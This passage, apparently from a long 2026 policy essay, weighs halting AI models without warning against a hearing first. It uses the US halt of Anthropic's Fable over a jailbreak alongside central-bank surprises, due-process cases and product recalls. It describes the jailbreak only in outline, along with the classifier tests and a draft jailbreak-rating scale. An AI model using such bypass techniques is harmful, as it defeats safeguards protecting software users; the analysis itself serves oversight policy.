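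The order gave allied governments no special treatment. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the US to exempt British people and companies. The US refused, and an American official called any such exemption "completely illogical". The order therefore shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals had been piloting the model. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A day's warning would have helped the hospitals, but it would not have addressed Philippe's objection to others having the power to cut off access.

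Members of Congress from both parties questioned the government's method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### The tests that ended the halt

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and on Monday they met government specialists, including the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to a US official, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agency heads approved them one by one.

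On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

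The new classifier that allowed Fable to return blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it supports Anthropic's argument about the first halt more than the government's. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the defenders who had complained about losing Fable got back a slightly less useful version.

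Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which would have been useful on 12 June. The draft has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first and fairly high on the last.

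### OpenAI's negotiated delay

OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, during the same weeks, and had been showing officials the model's abilities since before the Fable shutdown. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI proposed names and the government gave its views on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

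CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and he praised the government's technical skill, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But OpenAI had complied under protest and said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

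The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, while Fable was offline for 19. The delay caused far less anger, largely because nobody lost a model they were already using. No hospital, for example, had built GPT-5.6 into its work. Officials also had time to test before deciding, which they did not think they had with Fable.

The episode is weaker evidence for quiet negotiation than it looks, because OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced its rival's best models offline, an example it would have been foolish to ignore. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme. Yet a White House official told Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models. If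 a company volunteers for a delay, it has no order to challenge. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

### What a day of confidential talks might have changed

On Friday morning, officials could have brought Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and CAISI's testers together in confidence for a day to run the prompts from Amazon's report on several models and compare the results. Anthropic had done some of this by Friday evening, so it would have taken hours. Mowshowitz proposes a more telling test, using real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models cannot. The test would show whether someone using the technique on Fable gets any further than someone using the weaker models.

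The most likely gain was a narrower order. Amazon's technique bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the Glasswing partners were using Mythos with fewer safeguards by design, so the technique gave them nothing new. Officials could have left Mythos running for trusted partners and let Anthropic's foreign staff keep working on both models. Two weeks later Lutnick made much the same exceptions for Mythos. Officials might still have included Mythos because the NSA was worried about who had access to it, but Anthropic would at least have learned why. There would also have been time to warn hospitals and allied governments.

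A day of talks probably would not have kept Fable online. Specialists from both sides had most of this evidence when they met the following Monday, and the halt continued for another two weeks. Officials may have found it harder to withdraw an order than to hold one back, so a Friday meeting might have achieved more. But CAISI and the NSA still wanted changes after hearing Anthropic's case.

The risk was leaving a known hole in the safeguards open for another day. The technique used three ordinary words, and many people at Amazon, at Anthropic and in the government already knew about it or would have had to be told. An attacker who learned it could have found flaws in a lot of software in a day if the officials were right, or gained nothing that other models did not offer if Anthropic was. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it could have searched for people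 using the technique, though finding an attack would not have undone it. The company could also have gone to court. In the hours it did have on 12 June, it seems to have spent its effort trying to persuade officials by phone.

Suspending Fable for the day during the talks would have removed most of the danger. Anthropic had reason to hesitate, because a company that withdraws a model voluntarily has no order to appeal and no date for the model's return. Officials could have addressed that worry by setting a return date and a test Fable had to pass. Neither side has described such an offer.

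## The case for acting without warning, and what central banks show

Giving Anthropic a day's warning of the Fable halt would have carried a risk that officials could weigh against the benefits. But a day's warning would defeat the purpose of some measures, because people would act on the news before the measure took effect. Central banks provide the clearest examples, and the simplest is a promise to hold an exchange rate.

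Suppose a central bank will buy any number of euros at 1.20 Swiss francs each. On Monday it announces that it will stop on Friday, when everyone expects the euro to fall to 1.05 francs. A trader can borrow a million euros, sell them to the bank for 1.2 million francs, and buy a million euros back on Friday for 1.05 million. The trader keeps 150,000 francs, less the cost of the loan, and the bank loses 150,000 on the euros it bought. Every trader can work this out, so the bank must either buy enormous quantities of euros until Friday or stop buying on Monday.

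A hint is nearly as dangerous as an announcement. If traders see a one-in-three chance that the bank will stop, the same bet has an expected gain of 50,000 francs, because they can probably buy the euros back at about the price they sold them for if the bank keeps its promise. Officials who plan to end such a promise therefore have to keep defending it in public until they do.

The same reasoning applies wherever people can escape a measure by acting first. Someone hoarding untaxed cash can swap it for gold before the government cancels the notes, and a chief executive can call investors before the board votes, as Toner feared Altman would. Supporters of surprise reject the charge that it is unfair, because notice most helps those who can act on it fastest. A bank's trading desk would profit more from a day's warning than a family with savings would. They add that the authorities can still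 publish their reasons at once and answer to a court afterwards.

### The Federal Reserve's Saturday meeting, 1979

In August 1979 core consumer prices in the United States were rising at an annual rate of more than 12%. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been raising interest rates in steps too small to stop the rise. Its new chairman, Paul Volcker, wanted a more dramatic move. *The Reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2005) reconstructs what he did, largely from transcripts of the bank's closed meetings.

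The crisis Volcker faced that autumn arose partly because the Fed published one vote immediately and delayed another. On 18 September its policy committee raised its target for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Four members dissented, three of them because they wanted a bigger rise, but the Fed did not release that result immediately. Later that day the Fed's Board of Governors voted four to three to raise the rate at which the Fed lends to banks. All three dissenters opposed the rise, and the Fed announced this vote at once. Newspapers concluded that Volcker was losing his majority and that interest rates were near their peak. Gold, silver and copper prices swung wildly over the following days. Lindsey and colleagues think the reaction would very likely have been milder if the Fed had published both votes at once.

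Volcker then prepared to switch the Fed to controlling the quantity of bank reserves and letting the overnight rate move much more freely. He talked to the other Board members and asked two senior officials to draft a plan. On 29 September, on a flight to a conference in Belgrade, he told the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief economic adviser about the plan. Both made clear over the next few days that they disliked it, but President Carter never objected to Volcker directly. Volcker also consulted the German chancellor and other trusted foreign officials, who urged stern action.

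Volcker came home early, on 2 October, and his return set off rumours that the Fed was about to act. The presidents of the Fed's regional banks received the plan on Thursday, joined a conference call on Friday, and met secretly in Washington on Saturday 6 October. In an informal poll, five of those present preferred the old method, but the formal vote was unanimous. The Board then raised its lending rate by a full percentage point and tightened the rules on bank reserves. Volcker announced the changes at a press conference at six that evening, and the White House issued a statement of support the same day.

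The surprise got people's attention, as Volcker said on television four days later. It also let a divided committee present a united decision, and the press release stressed that the votes were unanimous. But secrecy doesn't seem to have been essential. The administration's sceptics knew about the plan for a week and did not stop him. The rumours even helped, since commodity prices fell on 3 October as traders guessed that the Fed would take tough action. Volcker had also waited for the public to be ready, having told the committee in August that people would not understand dramatic action without more of a sense of crisis.

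Acting without warning left people confused about what the Fed had decided. Peter Sternlight, one of the two officials who had drafted the plan, told securities dealers the following Tuesday that "we're in the midst of a learning process ourselves", which annoyed colleagues in Washington. The Fed did not release a full technical description until February 1980. A month later, one of its governors conceded that people still misunderstood the new method. The Fed had given itself little time to prepare an explanation, and the policy depended on people believing it would last.

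### The end of the Swiss franc floor, 2015

The Swiss National Bank (SNB) had a much better reason for secrecy, because it had made almost exactly the promise in the example above. In September 2011 it promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, to protect the Swiss economy from an overvalued franc. By January 2015 the euro was weakening, and the SNB had to buy more and more euros to keep that promise. Its chairman, Thomas Jordan, put the cost of continuing at 100 billion francs a month. In six months that would have come to about as much as Switzerland produces in a year, according to Swissinfo's *National Bank head defends currency move*.

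The officials kept defending the floor in public. On 5 January Jordan called it "absolutely central" for the economy. Three days before the SNB dropped it on 15 January, his deputy, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said it "must remain the pillar" of Swiss monetary policy. Bosley and Riecher quoted both statements on the 15th in *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion*.

Three people made the decision, and outside the SNB only the members of the Swiss cabinet heard about it shortly beforehand. Jordan said this secrecy had prevented insider trading, and he had picked a time when markets were busy so that everyone could trade on equal terms. The news did not leak, and traders did not react significantly until about 44 seconds after the announcement, according to a Bank of England analysis quoted in FinanceFeeds' *Viewpoint on BoE's SNB event study*. For a few seconds after that,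 nobody on the trading platform the Bank studied was offering francs for euros at any price.

*Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* (Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) found that the franc rose by nearly 41% against the euro within 20 minutes, then settled about 14% up. At the peak, a euro was worth about 0.85 francs. The large banks that normally stand ready to trade mostly held back for the first 15 minutes. Small investors who had bet against the franc with borrowed money could lose more than they had deposited, which left their brokers with the debt. WatersTechnology's *West Ham's Shirt Will Never be the Same Again* reports that Alpari and the New Zealand firm Global Brokers closed. LeapRate's *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015* reports that the much larger broker FXCM nearly went bankrupt. Trading in francs remained thinner and more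 volatile over the next two and a half months.

Swiss hotels and exporters would have suffered from a franc at 1.05 to the euro even with a warning. The lack of warning more plausibly explains the wild overshoot and the failed brokers. But a warning would have shifted losses to the SNB, which would have had to buy euros at 1.20 from everyone who wanted to sell. Jordan later said that delay would have brought an "enormous speculative attack", according to Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan*.

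Some of the harm was to the SNB's reputation. An economist at Deutsche Bank told Bosley and Riecher that the officials' "commentary now means nothing", and another thought the SNB would find it harder to move the franc just by talking. Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move* reports that Jordan denied the bank had lost credibility. Danthine later rejected the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump, according to Central Banking's *SNB’s Danthine*, but his own statement three days before the jump makes that hard to accept.

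Christine Lagarde, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said on television that she found it "a bit surprising" that Jordan had not contacted her, according to Business Recorder's *Lagarde said Swiss central bank did not warn IMF* (2015). Business Insider's *The IMF Didn't Know What The Swiss National Bank Had Planned* reports that she added that the IMF used to be the referee of currency changes. Mario Draghi, who ran the European Central Bank, also heard only afterwards. Jordan said both understood. Neither could restore the floor, so their irritation did the SNB little harm. OpenAI's directors annoyed Nadella in the same way, but he could offer jobs to Altman and the entire staff.

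Jordan did explain himself the same day, though not very well. He told reporters that the floor was "no longer justified", partly because the franc was less overvalued than it had been (Jordan 2015, *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*). Three months later, he told shareholders that the floor was no longer sustainable because holding it required rapidly growing currency purchases (Jordan 2015, *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*). The later explanation is stronger, and he had no reason to keep it from the market once the floor had gone in January.

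### India cancels its large banknotes, 2016

At 8 p.m. on 8 November 2016, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender the next day. The government wanted to curb counterfeiting, terrorist financing and "black money", meaning wealth hidden from the tax authorities. With a week's notice, people holding such wealth in cash could have spent it or exchanged it for other assets.

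Opponents challenged the decision in court, and the Supreme Court of India's *Vivek Narayan Sharma versus Union of India* (2023) describes the steps that led to it. The government and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had been talking confidentially since February 2016 and had worked on new notes, including the designs, inks and printing plates. The formal steps took little more than a day. The finance ministry wrote to the Reserve Bank on 7 November, asking its board to consider recommending the withdrawal. The board met at about 5 p.m. the next day and agreed, the cabinet approved the plan, and Modi was on television about three hours after the meeting began.

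The challengers put the cancelled notes at about 86% of the currency in circulation. People had until 30 December to hand them in. At first they could swap only 4,000 rupees for new cash, but could deposit any amount in a bank account if the bank had verified their identity. The challengers told the court that people had queued for hours, gone without meals and lost jobs. The majority accepted that citizens had suffered hardships. Secrecy probably made the shortage worse, since the authorities could hardly have stocked every bank branch with replacement notes beforehand without revealing the plan.

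About 98% of the cancelled money, by value, came back. If people had held large hoards of black money in cash, they should have had to abandon much of it. Either they held less of it in cash than the government thought, or they found ways to deposit it. They had more than seven weeks to do so, which gave them much of the time the surprise was meant to deny them. In 1978, when India cancelled other large notes, people had three days, plus another five if they could justify the delay. The Supreme Court later upheld that short deadline because a longer one would have let holders pass their notes to other people. The government's lawyer pointed to other benefits of the 2016 measure, such as more tax returns and more electronic payments, but the government could have pursued most of those without surprising anyone.

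The law allowed the government to cancel notes "on the recommendation" of the Reserve Bank's board, so the judges had to decide whether the board had really taken part in the decision. Four of the five thought it had. They read "recommendation" to mean a process of consultation, and they relied on the six months of talks and on minutes showing that the board had discussed the proposal. They dismissed the complaint about haste because, they said, such measures need speed and "utmost confidentiality". They cited a precedent from January 1978, when the government called a Reserve Bank official to Delhi on a pretext, gave him 24 hours to draft the order and barred him from contacting even his head office.

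Justice B.V. Nagarathna dissented because the proposal had come from the government, and she did not think the board's agreement to it counted as a recommendation. The board had "hardly twenty-four hours" to consider the proposal and relied on the government's assurances. She also noticed that the government wrote about black money and counterfeits, while the board was persuaded by the chance to bring more people into banking and electronic payment. In her view, the government needed an act of Parliament or an ordinance, a temporary law that the president can issue when Parliament is not sitting.

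Nagarathna has the better argument about the board. Six months of talks between officials of the two institutions could not tell the outside directors much if they were not in the room. The need for secrecy doesn't fully rebut this argument, because the 1978 government used an ordinance and still kept its plan secret. But her view would have made little practical difference by the time the court ruled in January 2023, more than six years after the event. Even she accepted that nobody could restore the old position. The majority had also declined to judge whether the measure achieved its aims. Carnegie Endowment's *Ideas and Institutions Issue #22* warned that judicial review loses an important part if courts cannot weigh a decision against its objectives.

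### Why central banks gave up surprise for ordinary decisions

Central bankers used to keep quiet about routine decisions too. Until the 1990s the Federal Reserve generally left traders to work out its interest-rate target from its dealings in the market. In February 1994 it began announcing changes on the day it made them. New Zealand adopted a public inflation target in 1990 and Britain in 1992, and both countries' central banks started publishing regular forecasts and explanations.

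They did this mainly because explaining a rate decision makes it more effective. A two-year interest rate is roughly the average of today's one-year rate and the one-year rate that lenders expect a year from now. If the current rate is 3% and the central bank persuades lenders that it will be 5% in a year, the two-year rate rises to about 4% immediately. Households and companies then start borrowing less before the bank does anything more. Lenders who cannot tell what the bank intends will guess, and in September 1979 they guessed wrong. Governments were also giving central banks more independence, and regular explanations let elected politicians check how the banks were using it. Officials still keep an ordinary decision secret until its release, because anyone who learns it early can trade on it.

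Ending a currency floor differs from raising interest rates because people who hear about it early act against the bank, whereas acting early on an expected rate rise helps the bank. The SNB faced both situations on the same morning in 2015. It dropped the floor with immediate effect but gave a week's notice that it would cut the interest rate on deposits held with it to minus 0.75%. News of the cut made francs less attractive at once, as the SNB wanted. A leak before it introduced the floor in 2011 would not have hurt much either, because traders would have bought euros and pushed the franc down. The SNB did inform the ECB that time.

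Central banks reserved surprise for cases where early news would start a rush. Anatoli Annenkov, an economist at Société Générale, told Bosley and Riecher that most central banks now tried to warn markets, but that the Swiss National Bank had "basically no other way" to end its exchange-rate floor.

### When surprise works

The SNB could end the floor on its own by no longer buying euros, and it did so before anyone could respond. Nobody else could easily reverse the decision, because only the SNB can create unlimited francs to sell for euros. The SNB did not need the approval of traders, brokers or the IMF for the decision to last.

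The Indian government could cancel the notes immediately, but it then needed banks to replace them and the whole population to cooperate for weeks. The Federal Reserve could similarly change its method in a day, but inflation would fall only if the Fed kept to the new method for years. Volcker told the committee that he regarded the change as temporary and wanted to reconsider it around the end of the year. Investors therefore had reason to wonder whether the Fed would give in, and announcing the change without warning could not settle that question.

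A power to act first and answer questions later is also much safer if the body using it can reverse the decision. A measure that opponents cannot undo is a good candidate for surprise, but if the body that took it cannot undo it either, a court's later ruling may come too late to help anyone. The Indian challengers, for example, would have gained little from winning in 2023.

### Which AI halts need surprise

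A company that runs a model on its own servers can halt it much as the SNB ended its floor. The company can cut off access within minutes, customers cannot restore it, and the company can switch the model back on if the halt was a mistake. Whether it should give any warning depends on the fault. If attackers could get around the model's safeguards, news of a coming halt might prompt them to rush to do so, and the company should act first. If the model has been giving people wrong advice about medicine doses, users who hear about the problem will mostly stop relying on it. An early announcement would then reduce the harm even before the halt, and give hospitals time to arrange a substitute.

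A government usually cannot halt a model alone, because the company's engineers have to shut it down. The Fable order worked because Anthropic chose to obey it, hours after the government's first deadline. A government might halt a model faster by ordering the cloud provider to cut off the servers, though this might take down other services. Otherwise the company always learns of the halt before it happens, and the government can only control how long before.

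The closest AI equivalent to ending the Swiss floor is an order forbidding a company to publish a model's weights. If the company learns on Monday that the order will take effect on Friday, it can publish on Tuesday, and anyone can then download a copy that no regulator can recall. Issuing the order without warning could prevent this, but would gain almost nothing once people have copies. An AI company is less certain to rush to publish than a trader is to rush to sell, because the company would still have to deal with the regulator afterward.

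Dismissing a chief executive does not meet the conditions well. OpenAI's directors could vote in secret, but the removal could not last unless the staff and Microsoft accepted it. Anthropic's trust would find it even harder to make a removal last if the founders and employees can overrule it.

A regulator that wants to be able to act without warning also has to be careful about what it says in ordinary times. If it regularly assures companies and customers that a model may stay in use, it will have to either repeat the assurance just before a halt, as Danthine did, or fall silent, which people will take as a warning. It can probably avoid this choice by always refusing to comment on possible halts, even when none is planned.

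## The case for a hearing first, and what product recalls show

Acting without warning is useful only if the halting body has its facts right. A body that plans in secret cannot ask the target to check those facts, and the target often knows more than anyone else. OpenAI's directors never let Altman answer the memo about him, and officials saw most of Anthropic's tests of weaker models only after ordering the Fable halt.

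Mistakes are also expensive, and customers who did nothing wrong bear part of the cost. People who have seen the halting body stop a harmless model will doubt its next order.

Supporters of a hearing add that a company complies more readily once it has been heard. It has one less grievance, and it may learn at the hearing that the regulator's evidence is stronger than it thought. Psychologists have tested the effect of being heard in experiments, though regulators mostly just assume it.

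Most people who favour a hearing before a halt accept an exception for real emergencies, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as an emergency. American courts have been working on that question for more than a century.

### What American courts weigh

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. This rule doesn't bind private boards, so Altman could not have relied on it. For a company facing a government order, the leading case is Mathews v. Eldridge, which concerned a disabled man's benefits.

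In 1972 officials decided that George Eldridge, who had received disability payments for four years, was fit to work. They wrote to him with their reasons and let him reply in writing, which he did. Then they stopped the payments. He could have a hearing in person only after the payments stopped, and he sued to get one first.

The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It called due process "flexible" and told courts to weigh three factors:

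- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how far more procedure would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure.

In 1970 the Court had granted people on welfare a hearing before their payments stopped. Eldridge's interest was weaker than theirs because disability payments did not depend on being poor, and if he won later, he would receive all the money he had missed. The risk of error seemed modest, since the decision rested mainly on doctors' written reports and a hearing in person would add little to them. Hearings for everyone in his position would have cost the government a lot.

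Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their house and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Back payment would not have undone that harm. An AI company is worse off in one way, because a government that wrongly halts its model will not normally compensate it for lost customers.

The Court did not put numbers on its three factors, but invented ones show how they interact. Suppose a regulator sees a 20% chance that a planned halt is a mistake, and a day's hearing would cut that to 10%. If a mistaken halt would cost $50 million, that 10-point drop makes the hearing worth $5 million. Now suppose the day's delay gives attackers a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected cost of waiting is $2 million, so the regulator should hold the hearing first. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $20 million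 and the regulator should act first.

A quick hearing after the halt weakens the case for a prior hearing a good deal. If the later hearing would end a mistaken halt within a day or two, at a cost of $2 million instead of $50 million, then holding a hearing beforehand saves only $200,000, which no longer justifies even the smaller risk. This holds only if a short halt does little damage, which may not be true for a hospital that depends on the model.

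### Bad poultry, a yacht and a house

The oldest emergency exception concerns food. Chicago's inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and the warehouse refused to hand them over without a hearing. The Supreme Court sided with the city in 1908. According to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors' finding about the food would not count against the owner in that lawsuit.

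The warehouse was right, though, that the poultry could have stayed in cold storage, under guard, while someone heard the case. According to the headnotes on Justia, the Court did not think this created a right to a hearing. It left the choice to lawmakers, who might reasonably fear that the owner would sell the food. But sealing a warehouse protects the public just as well as burning its contents, and is much easier to undo.

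Another exception covers property that the owner could hide. A company leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities there seized it after finding marijuana on board. The company knew nothing about the drugs or the seizure. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in 1974 because the yacht could have been "removed to another jurisdiction, destroyed, or concealed" if the owner had been warned, as quoted in Punch and Jurists' *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co*.

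The government later tried to use the same exception for a house. James Daniel Good pleaded guilty to a drug offence after police found drugs in his home in Hawaii. Four and a half years after the search, the federal government went to court to take the house and land, and seized them without telling him first. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property et al* (1993), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that he should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure.

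They reached that result by applying the *Mathews* factors. A person's control over a home weighs heavily. A judge who hears only the government is likely to make mistakes, because nobody speaks for an innocent owner. The government also had no pressing need to hurry, since land "cannot abscond", in the words of the official U.S. Reports text. Officials could have protected their claim by posting a notice on the property, and they had already waited more than four years, so they could hardly have argued that the matter was urgent.

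An AI model can resemble any of these. A model whose weights the company might publish is like the yacht, and one that will stay on the company's servers is more like the house. But even a model that stays there can hurt people while the case is being argued, as the poultry could have if the owner had sold it. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the target could escape the order and whether the danger would continue until the case is decided.

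### Bank Mellat and Kadi

British judges have reached a similar rule without using the three factors. In October 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large private Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme, without warning the bank first. According to UKSC Blog, the High Court found this fair because the bank could object before Parliament approved the order and could challenge it in court later.

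McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* reports that the Supreme Court disagreed in 2013, by six votes to three. Lord Sumption wrote for the majority, and The Hindu quotes him calling the duty to warn and hear the target of a drastic power "one of the oldest principles of what would now be called public law". According to a court summary published by the National Archives, the duty depends on the circumstances and may not apply if Parliament has excluded it, or if consulting the target would be impossible, impractical or self-defeating.

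The bank also won on the substance, because the majority thought the Treasury had no good reason to single it out from other Iranian banks. The bank could have made that argument in an afternoon in 2009, but because review came only later, it took nearly four years of litigation.

The European Court of Justice was more willing to allow action without warning in *Kadi* (2008). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the United Nations had listed him as associated with al-Qaeda. The court accepted that officials need not explain a first freeze or hear the person beforehand, since someone who was warned could move the money. But they had to give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person could answer them. Officials had never given Kadi their reasons, so the court annulled the measure as it applied to him. It kept the freeze in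 place for up to three months so that they could correct the fault.

The same court went further in 2011, in a case about an Iranian opposition group. It ruled that once a group's money is frozen, officials must show the group any new evidence before deciding to keep it frozen, because surprise no longer achieves anything. That reasoning applies well to AI. Even if officials were right to halt Fable on a Friday night without a hearing, the need for speed could not justify keeping it offline for weeks without one.

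### The wait before the US names a dangerous product

Product regulators make this choice far more often than courts do. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most household goods, such as toys and treadmills. To force a recall, it must usually first give the company a formal hearing, which can take years, or ask a court to act against an "imminently hazardous" product. It therefore negotiates nearly all of its recalls.

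The commission's fastest weapon is a public warning, but section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act slows that down. Before the commission can publish information that identifies a manufacturer, it generally has to follow these steps:

1. It sends the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before publication. Until 2008 the wait was 30 days.
2. It considers the manufacturer's comments and takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair.
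3. If the manufacturer still objects that the information is inaccurate and the commission wants to publish it, the commission gives at least five more days' notice. The manufacturer can use that time to ask a court to block publication.

The commission can shorten these waits by formally finding that public health and safety require it. The steps do not apply if the commission has gone to court over an imminent hazard, or has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule. A stricter provision covers the reports companies must file about defects in their own products. The commission generally must keep these reports confidential until it has agreed on a remedy with the company or started a case against it, though here too it can make an exception for public safety.

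Section 6(b) thus gives the company notice and consultation before a public warning, while the product stays on sale and in people's homes. A hearing before a halt delays only the halt, but the delay under Section 6(b) also keeps customers from protecting themselves, which many could do for free by not using the product.

### The Peloton Tread+

The exercise company Peloton sold the Tread+, a treadmill that cost more than $4,000 and stood high enough off the floor for a child to be pulled underneath. On 18 March 2021 its chief executive, John Foley, told customers in a letter that a child had died in an accident involving the machine. Peloton opposed the recall that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission wanted.

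On Saturday 17 April the commission published a warning without the company's agreement, which it rarely does. It told people with small children or pets at home to stop using the Tread+. It said it knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and released a video of a boy being dragged under the machine. Peloton called the announcement "inaccurate and misleading" and said families could keep using the treadmill if they followed the safety instructions.

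Peloton relented on 5 May and recalled about 125,000 machines. By then there had been 72 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machines, including 29 of injuries to children, such as broken bones and severe abrasions. Foley said the company had "made a mistake" in resisting the commission's request.

Thirty days passed between the letter and the warning. Section 6(b) was one reason, but investigators also needed time and the commission was trying to negotiate. The public warning produced a recall in 18 days, after private talks had failed to. Peloton's knowledge, which is supposed to be the main benefit of hearing from the company first, did not help much either. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for reporting the problem late. According to the commission, the company began receiving reports of the problem in late 2018 and had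 more than 150 by the time it filed its own report in March 2021.

Critics say the wait before naming a product prolongs harm, and they cite a worse case than Peloton's. On 5 April 2019 the commission and Fisher-Price jointly warned parents about the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, and mentioned ten deaths. Three days later the magazine Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32. It had found the additional deaths because the commission had accidentally sent it data with the product names left in. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that same week. After the Peloton warning, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Jan Schakowsky proposed a bill to repeal section 6(b).

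Manufacturers reply that a false alarm can ruin a product and that few people read the correction. They also point out that accident reports often come from people who have misunderstood what happened. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the commission from putting a report about a baby's death in its public database, after finding that the report misleadingly linked the death to the company's product. Food regulators have made larger mistakes. In June 2008, during a salmonella outbreak, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Americans not to eat several kinds of raw tomato. Investigators later found the strain on peppers but never on a tomato, and tomato growers estimated that they lost more than $100 million.

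The manufacturers are right that false alarms happen, but that justifies a short wait with a firm end better than it justifies the present system. A company usually needs a few days to show that a report concerns somebody else's product, and any delay beyond that most benefits companies with no good answer. The procedure also gives only the company a say. The families who own the treadmill have something to lose too, but nobody asks them whether they would prefer an early warning that might be wrong.

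### Food recalls in days

Congress gave food companies a much faster procedure in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. It applies if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated, or lacks a required allergen label, and that it will cause serious illness or death.

1. The FDA gives the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily.
2. If the company refuses or does not act in time, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell its distributors and customers to stop too.
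3. The company can have an informal hearing as soon as possible, and no later than two days after the order.
4. After the hearing, or once the company has passed up the chance, the FDA either orders a recall or withdraws the order.

Only the head of the FDA can order the recall, so a nervous official lower down cannot do it alone.

It makes sense to stop sales before the hearing and order a recall only afterward, because a stop on sales is quick and easy to reverse, while a recall is hard to undo once customers have thrown the food away. The voluntary stage gives the company a warning, but the company has little to gain from rushing out food that it may soon have to pay to collect.

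The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, more than seven years after Congress passed the law. The order was against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Nevada company that had refused to cooperate. Its products made from kratom, a plant with mild opioid effects, had tested positive for salmonella. Other companies had agreed to voluntary recalls, probably because they knew the FDA could order one if they refused. Offering a company a voluntary recall works much better when the regulator can follow the offer with an order the same week, which the product safety commission could not do with Peloton.

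The Fable halt had no such deadline. Anthropic's engineers met government specialists within three days of the Friday order, but nobody was then required to confirm or withdraw the order. A rule like the food law's would have required officials to decide by Sunday night whether their evidence justified a longer halt.

### Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has halted AI systems in public use twice, both times before any formal hearing. It licenses driverless cars and can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public.

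On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met with the DMV the next day, but the DMV learned of the dragging only later, from another agency.

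Cruise's staff have a partial explanation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the company, which filed the firm's report with state regulators (Cruise, 2024). The investigators found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, and that staff planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection probably spoiled the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The investigators did not interview the regulators, so this is mostly Cruise's side, but it is still damning.

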